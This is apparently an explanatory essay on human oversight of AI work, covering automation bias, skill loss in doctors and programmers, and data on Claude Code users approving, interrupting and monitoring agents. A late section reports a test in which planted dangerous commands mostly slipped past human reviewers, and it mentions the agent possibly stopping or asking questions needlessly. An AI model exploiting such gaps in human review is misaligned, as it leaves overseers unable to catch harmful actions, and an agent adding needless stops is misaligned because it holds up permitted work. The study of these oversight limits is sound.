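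Suppose the AI puts the odds that a statement is true at one to four, and a search turns up evidence that doubles those odds. The odds are now one to two, so the statement is probably false. A person who treats the evidence as multiplying the odds by six gets six to four and answers "true", even though she gave the AI's estimate the right weight. She needs to learn how often her own searches mislead her. Telling her that the AI is reliable would not help, because she already believes it.

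In an earlier analysis, Agarwal's team blamed the radiologists' mistakes on too little confidence in the AI, so the cause may differ from job to job. Poor weighing of the evidence also does not account for most errors. The researchers attribute at least 7.7% of the fact-checkers' wrong answers to it, and many of the rest were probably cases in which neither the person nor the AI knew enough.

Dell'Acqua's recruiters showed misplaced confidence too. Those given flawless recommendations still overrode about 15% of them, wrongly each time. Recruiters who reported a lot of experience gained 10.9 percentage points from the flawless system, while the others gained 16.8. This difference could be chance with so few recruiters, but it fits the idea that experts are more willing to trust their own judgement, which helps only when they have knowledge the system lacks.

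The fact-checking experiment is also relevant to whether firms should use weaker AI to keep people alert. People made less effort when the AI was nearly certain, but this barely reduced the quality of their own evidence, and giving them the AI's full estimate still produced the best results. This is better evidence than the recruiter experiment, which had far fewer participants and a borderline result. However, the fact-checkers were paid for each statement and learned the answer straight away, so they had more reason to stay alert than many supervisors do.

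### When a person improves on the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the most extensive comparison of people, machines and the two together. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different tasks, it divides each difference in performance by how much performance typically varied. On this scale, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

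People working with AI did better than people alone (an effect size of 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (an effect size of 0.23). In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a clerk does when approving a payment.

When people were better than the AI at the task, the combination did better than either alone, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone, by 0.54.

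Two tasks from one of the pooled studies show the difference. The AI was right 73% of the time in both tasks, which drew participants from the same pool and used the same kind of interface.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Both | If the person always knew which to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 88% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 95% |

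The last column assumes that the person and the AI make unrelated mistakes. People came close to that limit on the birds. They were barely better than chance on the hotel reviews, so they had almost no basis for deciding when to overrule the AI and often chose badly. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, checking work takes much the same skill as doing it, which is also why Bainbridge thought supervisors should keep their skills.

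The combination of person and AI beat the better of the two working alone by 0.19 on tasks that involved producing something, such as text or images, but fell short by 0.27 on tasks that involved choosing between fixed options. Only 34 results came from tasks that involved producing something, and their true average could be zero, but the difference between the two types of task is unlikely to be due to chance. Verification usually means choosing between fixed options, since the checker either accepts or rejects the work.

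Most of these experiments predate today's AI systems, and as machines improve, there will be more tasks where adding a person makes the result worse. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, in their fact-checking task. The best arrangement would still send a substantial share of statements to people, though far fewer than with GPT-4o, and would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI. The estimate assumes that people would respond to a given probability from the new model as they did to the same probability from the old one.

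### What helps people check

Many designers show people an explanation of the AI's answer or a measure of its confidence to help them tell good answers from bad. Across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, neither aid significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. The average could hide explanations that help in some jobs and mislead in others, but it gives a firm no reason to expect that adding them will make its checkers better.

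Selective referral, in which the machine decides some cases alone and sends the rest to a person, did better. In the fact-checking experiment, if the AI estimates that a statement is true with probability x, the AI alone is right with a probability of x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The researchers compared this with how often people were right at each value of x when they could see the estimate. For example, if people are right 90% of the time when the estimate is 95% and 68% of the time when it is 60%, the AI should decide alone at 95% and a person should decide at 60%.

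Agarwal and colleagues used the first stage to design five arrangements, which they tested in the second. They predicted the accuracy of each to within 1.6 percentage points. In the most accurate arrangement, the AI decided the cases where it was nearly certain, and people decided the rest after seeing its estimates. Withholding those estimates made no detectable difference, so nearly all of the benefit came from dividing the cases well. Similarly, the radiology researchers calculated from their own data that most cases should go to either the radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction.

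When people had to make every decision themselves, as the law may require, those given the estimates were significantly more accurate than those without them. A signal with three levels, like a traffic light, worked about as well as an exact probability.

People might also rely on a machine less blindly if they had to commit to an answer of their own first. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, some participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, while others had to wait for the AI's answer or ask for it. These participants accepted wrong recommendations less often than those who saw the recommendation and an explanation straight away. However, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so a firm that lets its staff choose their software may end up without those designs. In the radiology experiment, one group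 of 35 radiologists read each X-ray without the AI before reading it again with the AI's prediction, and the researchers found no evidence that this order affected the quality of their diagnoses. Committing first may protect people against accepting an answer without thinking, which was not the radiologists' main problem.

Planted errors also address people's tendency to overlook rare things more often than common ones. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered pictures for a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. In later experiments, short bursts of pictures in which tools were common, with feedback after each answer, helped volunteers find more of the rare ones afterwards. So planted errors may improve a checker's ability to spot errors as well as her pay. They may also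 cause more false alarms. Wolfe's team found that rarity mainly makes people quicker to answer "nothing there", and planting errors has the opposite effect.

In 1996, Parasuraman and two colleagues tested a version of Bainbridge's advice on falling attention. Volunteers did the engine task by hand for ten minutes in the middle of a session, and they caught more failures after the automatic system took over again.

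Some remedies for automation bias have had mixed results. In one study, holding people responsible for the accuracy of their decisions reduced the bias. Training about the bias made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but no more likely to notice what the machine had failed to report. Adding a second person did not help with such omissions either. If a firm requires two people to sign every payment, both may therefore rely on the software.

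### Rarer errors, longer shifts and changing machines

The machines in these experiments made many more mistakes than a firm would tolerate in payment software. Dell'Acqua's two imperfect systems were wrong 15% and 25% of the time, and GPT-4o was wrong on about 27% of the statements. Experimenters need frequent errors to learn anything in a short session. If a system had been wrong 1% of the time, only about a quarter of the recruiters would have encountered any errors in their 32 applications. Wolfe's results suggest that checkers would miss a larger share of errors when errors are that rare, so the experiments probably make people look more vigilant than they would be with a very reliable machine.

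Sessions were short too. The recruiters worked for about an hour, and the typical fact-checker spent less than half an hour judging statements. Nobody checked the same software every day for a year. On the other hand, participants had little at stake beyond a small bonus, while an employee who approves a ruinous payment may lose her job. The fact-checkers also saw the correct answer after every statement, which gave them an unusually good chance to learn how far to trust the AI, whereas a clerk may never hear about the errors she let through.

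A recruiter, a radiologist or a fact-checker also judges one thing at a time and can usually see the evidence behind it. Someone who reviews an agent's work may have to find one wrong step among a hundred, or a fault in a long program that runs without reporting an error. Reviewers must detect and locate an error before these findings about trust apply, and language models have trouble with both steps. The percentages from these experiments are therefore a poor guide to how many of an agent's errors a reviewer will catch.

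None of the machines learned during the experiments. Dell'Acqua gave his recruiters eight practice applications to get to know their AI, and what they learned about it stayed true to the end. If the AI had been learning, that knowledge would gradually have gone out of date. Parasuraman's volunteers stayed alert when reliability kept changing, but those changes included frequent failures. A machine that learns well makes fewer and fewer errors, so it approaches the steady reliability under which his volunteers missed two failures in three.

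Selective referral is also vulnerable to such changes. It worked in the fact-checking experiment because the AI's estimates were accurate, and the researchers had adjusted them using almost 42,000 statements with known answers. But when the researchers checked a sample of 50 of those answers, they disagreed with three and could not settle three more. A firm that refers invoices based on the software's confidence rating would need its own settled cases, and would have to test after each update whether payments rated 95% certain are still right 95% of the time.

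## Whether supervisors keep the skill to supervise

When a firm tests its invoice software, someone has to work out the right answers for the test invoices. The clerks who can do this learned to recognise a bad invoice by processing thousands of invoices. The software now does that work, so a clerk who joins the firm today gets much less practice. Bainbridge worried about the skills of both experienced operators and newcomers. Economists have mostly modelled the effect on newcomers, while the best-known medical study is about experienced clinicians.

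### Lost practice and recorded expertise

Catalini and colleagues call the threat to newcomers the "Missing Junior Loop". They treat experience as a stock that practice fills and time drains:

change in experience = δ × E^γ × (M + σP)^(1−γ) − d × S

S is the stock of experience, E is time spent on education, M is time spent on routine work, and P is time spent on simulated practice. An hour of simulation is worth σ hours of real work, where σ is between 0 and 1. People learn at speed δ and lose experience at rate d, and γ is the importance of theory relative to practice. Because education and practice are multiplied together, someone who never practises gains no experience however long she studies.

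Suppose γ is 0.3, nobody uses simulators, and automation removes 90% of routine work. People then gain experience at 0.1^0.7, or 20%, of the old rate, and their stock of experience eventually settles at 20% of its old level. If they spend the freed time on simulations that are half as good as real work, the stock settles at 66%. In a field where theory matters more, with γ at 0.8, the stock settles at 63% even without simulators.

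The decline is slow, and half of it takes about 14 years if d is 5% a year. A firm that stops training juniors saves money immediately and still has plenty of experienced staff a decade later.

The equation leaves out the experience people gain from checking machine work, so hours spent checking add nothing to S. A clerk who checks 30 payments and later hears which ones were wrong has surely learned something. Catalini and colleagues argue that juniors learn by working beside experts and noticing which facts the experts ignore, but a junior could also learn this by watching an expert check machine work. The model therefore probably overstates the loss of skill where checkers find out whether they were right.

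In their other mechanism, the Codifier's Curse, experts add to the knowledge available to machines as they work. Each hour of expert steering and checking in the model adds β, the share of that work that computers manage to record. The most valuable records are of unusual cases. Once the clerk has resolved an unusual bill and the software has stored her answer, similar bills stop reaching her. She keeps what she knows, but her successor never gets to work through such a bill himself.

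People can also learn by writing down what they know. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 Microsoft developers about what AI newly lets them do. About 45% described doing familiar work faster, 37% described work that had been beyond their reach, and 12% described new kinds of work, such as building for AI agents and directing them. The developers said they learned new skills with AI while turning their tacit knowledge into written standards to guide it. Junior developers could read those standards too. But these are the developers' own reports, and nobody tested their skills without the AI.

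### An economy with two possible outcomes

A firm that keeps routine work for juniors pays for training that may benefit its rivals when the juniors leave. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) shows how this could leave the same economy in either of two lasting states.

In their model, people start as workers, gain skill from the tasks they do, and later become managers for good. Managers create new tasks, such as new product lines, with the help of the same technology that automates old ones. Workers' skill grows at the rate

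φ = δ(f − τ)

where f is the number of tasks that exist, τ is the number that machines do, and δ is how much workers learn from each task they keep. Cheaper technology tends to raise τ, because machines become the cheaper choice for more tasks. It can also raise f, because it helps managers create tasks. Whether workers learn more or less depends on which effect is larger.

The high-learning and low-learning states each sustain themselves. In the high-learning state, workers learn quickly, so they put off becoming managers. Skilled labour is then plentiful and cheap, which gives firms less reason to automate. This leaves many tasks to people, who keep learning quickly as a result. In the low-learning state, workers have little to gain by waiting and become managers almost at once. The few remaining workers earn high wages, so firms automate more of the work. The managers have little skill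 and create few new tasks, so the next generation learns slowly too.

The table shows solutions to the simplified version of these equations for an invented economy in which 5% of people leave each year and newcomers replace them.

| Price of the technology | Yearly growth in workers' skill, high-learning state | Yearly growth in workers' skill, low-learning state |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.3% | 2.1% |
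| 90 | 4.6% | 0.9% |
| 80 | 4.8% | 0% |

As the technology gets cheaper, learning speeds up in one state and slows down in the other. At a price of 80, machines in the low-learning state do every task, and nobody learns anything on the job. Afrouzi and colleagues call this a human-capital trap. The technology and the people are the same across the columns. Total output, after paying for the technology, is lower in the low-learning state. But firms' profits are almost the same in both, so a firm could not tell from its accounts that something had gone wrong.

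Workers can't fix this by offering to work for less, because one person's pay is too small to change a firm's decision to automate a task. Afrouzi and colleagues contrast this with a model by Garicano and Luis Rayo, in which a novice deals directly with one expert. In that model, training survives if the novice and expert together gain more from it than it costs. A trainee lawyer who works for a single partner may be closer to that case, while one of 500 clerks in a payments centre may be closer to the trap.

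The remedy in the model has two parts, a tax on the profits from automated tasks and a subsidy for spending on new ones. Both have the same rate:

rate = 1 − (1 − κ)^(η−1)

κ is the discount that firms should apply to the cost of a worker's labour because the work also teaches her something. The number η measures how easily one product can replace another, and it is 4 in the numerical example. If κ is 5%, the rate is about 14%. It is highest when the economy is closest to the trap. A tax on the technology itself could backfire, because it would also make new tasks more expensive to create.

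Afrouzi and colleagues prove that the best outcome is one possible equilibrium under this policy, but they do not show that an economy already in the trap would escape it. An economy where work offers little scope for learning usually has only one possible outcome instead of two. They chose the numbers in their example without estimating them from data. The managers in their model create work rather than check it, so the model applies to oversight only if checkers get their skill from the same routine tasks.

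### What people learn while a machine helps

In both models, people learn by doing the work. Several experiments have tested what happens to that learning when AI does part of the work.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on programmers learning an unfamiliar tool. The study came from Anthropic, which sells AI coding assistants. According to InfoQ (2026), 52 mostly junior engineers completed two tasks with Trio, a code library for running several operations at once, and then took a quiz. Half had an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, and the rest had only documentation and web search.

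The group with AI scored about 50% on the quiz and the group without it about 65%, according to the news site The Decoder. If scores follow a bell curve, about three-quarters of the people without AI did better than the average person with it. The AI group was not significantly faster, taking about 23 minutes against 25. The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions, according to the coding blog Engineer's Codex. Finding faults in code is also a large part of supervising a coding agent.

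Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who asked it to explain concepts scored 65% or more, about as well as people without AI, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned only access to AI. Participants chose how to use it, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked more questions and also learned more.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a field experiment in which nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practised mathematics with a plain version of GPT-4, with a version that gave hints without revealing the answer, or without AI. According to the public broadcaster KQED, students with the plain version solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% worse on a later test that everyone took without AI.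 Students with the hint-giving version solved 127% more problems in practice, and the hints largely prevented the drop in test scores.

A manager watching the practice sessions would have thought that both groups with AI were learning faster than the group without it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) reports the same problem in an experiment with logic puzzles. Participants worked without AI, then with help on request, then without it again. For those who asked for help, scores from the second stage led to overestimates of how well they would do alone.

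Wu and colleagues also varied the price of asking for help, and people asked more often when the price was lower. Those who asked did worse afterwards, and those who put more of their own effort into the puzzles improved more. Weaker solvers may ask for help more often, which could bias this comparison, so the researchers used a statistical model to separate each person's starting ability from later changes. The model reduces that bias but can't remove it as random assignment would.

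Longer-term evidence comes only from records of what people chose to do. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed more of a pattern that the study links to AI use generally improved more slowly, except for those who had qualified for two elite competitions. Among recent entrants who had reached one of these competitions, those who moved further towards the pattern did better at programming without AI. The study's explanation is that strong programmers use AI to practise more, while others use it to avoid practising, and only the first group gets through a contest that bans AI. The records fit this explanation, but people who reach elite contests differ from other users in many ways besides how they use AI.

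### Endoscopists before and after AI

The main evidence on whether experienced professionals keep their skills comes from colonoscopy. A doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, while an AI system marks suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Although the clinics used AI on randomly chosen days after introducing it, the before-and-after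 comparison was observational.

A later Norwegian trial reached a different result. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Every doctor went through the phases in that order, so the comparison was not randomised either. The trial counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres, whether or not they were adenomas.

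| Share of colonoscopies with a finding | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, on days between AI days | After the AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | n/a |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | n/a | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | n/a | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group. The margin of error for the experienced doctors excludes a fall as large as the main Polish estimate, but it overlaps with the Polish study's margin.

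There are good reasons to doubt that the Polish doctors lost skill. They had practised for 27.6 years on average, and Budzyń and colleagues argue that such doctors' skills are unlikely to change much in three months. They argue this to rule out other trends over time, but it also counts against rapid deskilling. The clinics also became much busier, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second.

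The 25.3% in the table is also puzzling, because even with AI the doctors found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier, though this difference could be chance. If they had lost only the ability to work alone, the AI should have made up for it. Either the doctors were contributing less even when the AI was on, or something else, such as the workload or the mix of patients, lowered detection on all days. The researchers favor the first explanation, and suspect that earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI because the doctors in those trials' comparison groups had already come to rely on it.

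Both studies could be right if the Polish doctors kept their skill but paid less attention. They were still using the AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors in the last phase had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. Budzyń and colleagues also think reliance on AI could make doctors less motivated and less focused when they work without it. A doctor used to the AI's help may search less carefully on days without it, but return to searching carefully after they stop using it altogether.

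The Norwegian results are less reassuring about newcomers than they look. The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the AI, but after it was taken away, they did not find significantly more than they had before using it. An average of 17 months had passed by then, and doctors at that stage might be expected to improve anyway. If so, the lack of a significant gain could mean that they learned less than they would have without the AI. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, too few to show much.

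Other observational studies had more encouraging results. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. A journal editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal, but doctors could have improved over three years for many other reasons. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reviewed the records of six endoscopists and reported that those who had trained with AI later had better results. With so few people, one or two talented trainees could account for the difference.

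### From a lost lesson to a lost generation

The randomised experiments support the first step in both economic models, which is that people learn less from a task when AI does the thinking. The experiments do not test the remaining steps, in which the losses build up over a career, experts become scarce, and firms fail to respond.

They also measure something slightly different from Afrouzi's model, in which automation takes tasks away from workers while δ, the amount they learn from each remaining task, stays fixed. In the experiments, everyone had the same tasks, and AI changed how much they learned from each one. Handing over the code lowered δ, while the tutor's hints mostly preserved it. When Afrouzi and colleagues raised δ in their numerical example, learning improved in the low-learning state and fell slightly in the high-learning one. AI that teaches well could therefore make the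 trap less severe, even if it automated just as many tasks.

The other gap is that the programmers took their quiz straight after the tasks, so the results can't show what happens to their skills over time. An engineer who does badly on the quiz may learn the library a month later, when a bug forces her to, or she may delegate again each time, so that a small loss repeats for years.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a "stock–formation gap" in the evidence. Records of AI use cover millions of people but mostly show them applying skills they already have, while controlled studies can measure whether people form new skills, but not on that scale. The paper accepts that current evidence does not show AI eroding learning across the economy. Afrouzi and colleagues cite a sharp fall in entry-level hiring in office jobs exposed to AI since late 2022, while employment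 of older workers in the same jobs held steady or grew. The models predict this pattern if firms automate juniors' tasks, but the job data don't measure how much the remaining juniors learn.

There is good evidence that careless use of AI reduces how much people learn in the short run, but little evidence yet about whether a generation of supervisors will lack skill. If the decline is as slow as in Catalini's equation, a shortage would already be hard to fix by the time the evidence was clear, because new experts take years to train.

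### Which skills a supervisor needs

Not every lost skill matters for oversight. A clerk who checks payments no longer needs to type figures quickly, and a programmer who reviews an agent's code can look up the exact form of a command. Both still need to know what a correct result looks like, find the source of an error, and recognise cases unlike those the machine handles well. Supervisors who also set goals need to know which results are worth having.

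By that standard, the programming experiment is more worrying than if it had tested writing code from memory, because its quiz covered concepts, reading code and debugging, which a reviewer needs even if she no longer writes code. The mathematics test is less directly related to supervision, since it measured whether students could solve problems alone. But the bird and hotel-review experiments suggested that judging work takes some of the same skill as doing it.

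How much unaided skill a supervisor needs also depends on whether she will ever have to work without the AI. If the AI is always running, a hospital should care most about how many adenomas the doctor and the AI find together. The doctor's own skill still counts, because she has to move the camera so that the AI can see the bowel wall, and notice what it fails to mark. If the system can break down, or an update can make it worse, the doctor also has to be able to manage alone. This ability matters more when the work can't wait, as when a pilot has to land a plane. A hospital can sometimes postpone an examination, and a firm that uses AI for payments could wait a day for the software to come back.

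### Practice on purpose

Catalini and colleagues put most of their hope in simulated practice, which would let people gain experience without doing routine work for pay. They expect AI to create personalised simulations that are far more efficient than ordinary training on the job. But their own equation caps σ at 1, so an hour of simulation never teaches more than an hour of real work. In some jobs simulation probably can teach more, since a simulator can show a pilot more engine failures in an afternoon than he would meet in a career. However, they cite no trial in which people who trained on simulations later supervised machines better.

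There is a little more evidence for scheduled manual work. Parasuraman's volunteers caught more failures after ten minutes of doing the engine task by hand. But that experiment tested attention within one session, and a supervisor has to keep her skill for years. Catalini's equation suggests that, with γ at 0.3 and no simulators, people would have to keep about 37% of their old routine work to preserve even half of their experience. That calculation counts all practice equally, and a firm could do better by choosing instructive cases.

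The Polish study accidentally tested the same remedy. After the AI arrived, the doctors still did 648 of their 1,382 colonoscopies (47%) without it. If AI did cause the fall in detection, that much practice was not enough to prevent it. More practice of the same kind would then be the wrong remedy, because the doctors would not have forgotten how to find adenomas. They would need a reason to search as carefully on the days without AI, such as regular reports of how many they find on those days.

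For newcomers, the experiments suggest cheaper changes. A firm can set its AI to give trainees hints instead of finished work, as the mathematics tutor did, or have trainees attempt a task before they ask for help. Both take extra time now, and trainees under pressure to finish will be tempted to get the answer elsewhere. A firm that judges trainees by their output with AI rewards them for doing so. It would do better to test them occasionally without AI, as the programming contests do.

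In the invoice office, a trainee could process 50 old invoices by hand each month, including some that the software once got wrong, and compare her answers with the agreed correct ones. She would get practice with feedback, and the manager would learn whether she can be trusted to check the software's work. The manager would have to keep adding recent cases as the software learns. Someone also has to decide the correct answers for those cases, which is easiest while the people who learned the work by hand are still there.

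## Records of software work done with coding agents

People who work with coding agents still make most planning decisions, while the agents make most execution decisions. This is the main finding of Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions that about 235,000 people had with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

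A typical session has about four exchanges. In each one, the user writes an instruction and Claude takes about ten actions, such as reading a file, changing code or running a command. Four messages can therefore set off about 40 actions, and the user could hardly specify each one.

### How a model counted the decisions

To protect users' privacy, no researcher read the transcripts. Another Claude model listed the meaningful decisions in each session, sorted them into planning and execution, and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. The choice of approach counted as planning. Execution included decisions about which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run.

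Suppose the manager of an invoice office asks Claude for a program that lists every supplier whose prices have risen by at least 2% this year. She has made the planning decisions and leaves Claude the execution decisions, such as which records to read and how to compare the prices.

Many cases are less clear. If Claude proposes three approaches and the user picks one, the classifier could reasonably attribute the decision to either the user or Claude. The choice of programming language counts as execution, although a team may have to keep using that language for years. The shares also count every decision equally, so a user could make seven of ten planning decisions while Claude makes the one that determines what the project will cost.

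A Claude model may also judge Claude's part in the work differently than a person would. Anthropic checked some of the model's classifications against automatic logs, which showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that the model had labelled as creating or changing code. But the logs can't be used to check who made a decision. The model's classifications also matched those of a stronger model in most sessions, though two models can share a bias. Anthropic did not treat human labels as ground truth because the sessions may be too long and complex for people to label reliably.

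The study leaves out sessions in which a program or a single user command starts Claude Code, which then runs without further conversation. Anthropic says such use makes up a substantial share of activity. People probably make fewer decisions in those sessions, so the 70% figure applies only to people who stay in the conversation.

### What the user's knowledge changes

The classifier also rated how much each user seemed to know about the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating depended on knowledge of the problem, so an accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert if she knew exactly what rules her script had to apply.

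A novice's instruction typically set off about five actions and 600 words of output, and an expert's set off 12 actions and 3,200 words. Much of this gap comes from differences in the work. When Anthropic adjusted for the kind of task, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the scale from novice to expert added 9% to the actions and 13% to the words. Over all four steps, that comes to about 41% more actions and 63% more words.

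Experts also succeeded more often than novices. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the classifier judged that the user had achieved the goal and found hard evidence of it, such as a passing test. Novices met this standard in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher met it in 28% to 33%. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

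The user's occupation mattered less. Among sessions that produced code, 34% of those by people in software jobs had a verified success, compared with 29% of those by people in other jobs. This fits Brynjolfsson's forecast that knowing what to ask for will become more valuable than being able to do the work.

The ratings of expertise and success come from the same transcripts, which could explain part of the link between them. The classifier considered what users asked Claude to verify when it rated their expertise. A user who asks for a test may therefore get a higher expertise rating, and if the test passes, it also counts as evidence of success. A session that goes smoothly might also make its user look more expert. A passing test also doesn't show that anyone later found the software useful, which Anthropic could not observe.

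### Approving actions and interrupting them

Claude Code originally asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that users require fewer of these approvals as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

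But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% among people with around ten sessions. A turn is everything Claude does from receiving an instruction until it next stops.

Automatic approval and interruption can both become more common because a user who lets the agent run can stop a bad step only by interrupting. A user who approves every step can refuse a bad one before it happens, so she rarely needs to interrupt. Anthropic concludes that experienced users replace step-by-step approval with active monitoring.

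The interruption rate could also rise without anyone watching more closely, because experienced users may set longer tasks. If a user has a 0.5% chance of interrupting after each action, she will interrupt about 5% of turns with ten actions and 9% of turns with 19. Anthropic notes that experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more human input.

The most experienced users are also unusually heavy users. The comparison covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the February report averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that much may have been more willing to trust it from the start.

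An interruption shows that a user was present and acted, but not that the user caught an error. Claude classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they interrupt to add context or correct something in only about three turns in 100. The rate also doesn't measure how closely they watched the 91% of turns they did not interrupt.

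Claude also stops on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. This is some evidence for the hierarchy models, in which workers have to know when they are stuck. But Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and a count of questions leaves out the errors that Claude never asked about.

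### Approving single actions and whole plans

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to carry out single actions, but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Both figures come from Anthropic's product announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Auto mode replaces most permission requests with a classifier that checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems.

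An approval rate of 97% would be right if 97% of the actions were harmless, and most of them probably are. The higher rejection rate for plans also does not prove that people check plans better. A user may reject a sound plan because it made her realise she wants something else, but she has little reason to refuse a harmless command. To measure how well people check, researchers need to know which requests were dangerous.

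Anthropic had a research vendor run a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

| Who blocked the dangerous command | Testers' sessions |
|---|---|
| Both the tester and auto mode | 137 |
| Only auto mode | 800 |
| Only the tester | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. If both had to approve each command, they would have blocked 89.6%, so the testers added almost nothing to auto mode's classifier. The share that testers blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which resembles the decline that Mackworth found in his servicemen.

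The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a mistake than real developers would. The announcement also omits how often auto mode blocked safe commands during the study, and a classifier can catch more dangerous commands by blocking more commands overall. Anthropic sells the product and benefits when people let it run for longer. Even so, the testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so real users could catch three times as many and still miss most of them.

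Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced that it would extend the change to most Claude apps. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. In ordinary work, a machine now does much of the step-by-step checking, while people check the plan and the result.

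### Where the extra code goes

At one software company, the number of finished changes grew much faster than the number of people who could review them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a goal to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues usually review before someone merges it.

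Active developers wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after she began using AI tools, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two other methods, which compare developers only with coworkers who had not yet started using AI, gave average increases of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time, but its true size remains uncertain.

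The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Most of the estimated gain came as developers accumulated experience with the tools, not when they first adopted them. They may have learned to plan and delegate better, but the models also improved during the same months. When He and colleagues tested for jumps after each new model, they found an equally large jump after an invented release date in August 2025. These records therefore don't show how much of the gain came from developers' learning and how much from better models.

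Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The next table applies He and colleagues' percentages to every 100 pull requests the company used to produce.

| | Before the increase | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
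| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People reviewed more code, but the number of changes that no person reviewed grew ninefold. Reviews with written comments grew only about as fast as the number of reviewers, so most of the extra human reviewing was approval without comment. The share of pull requests that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

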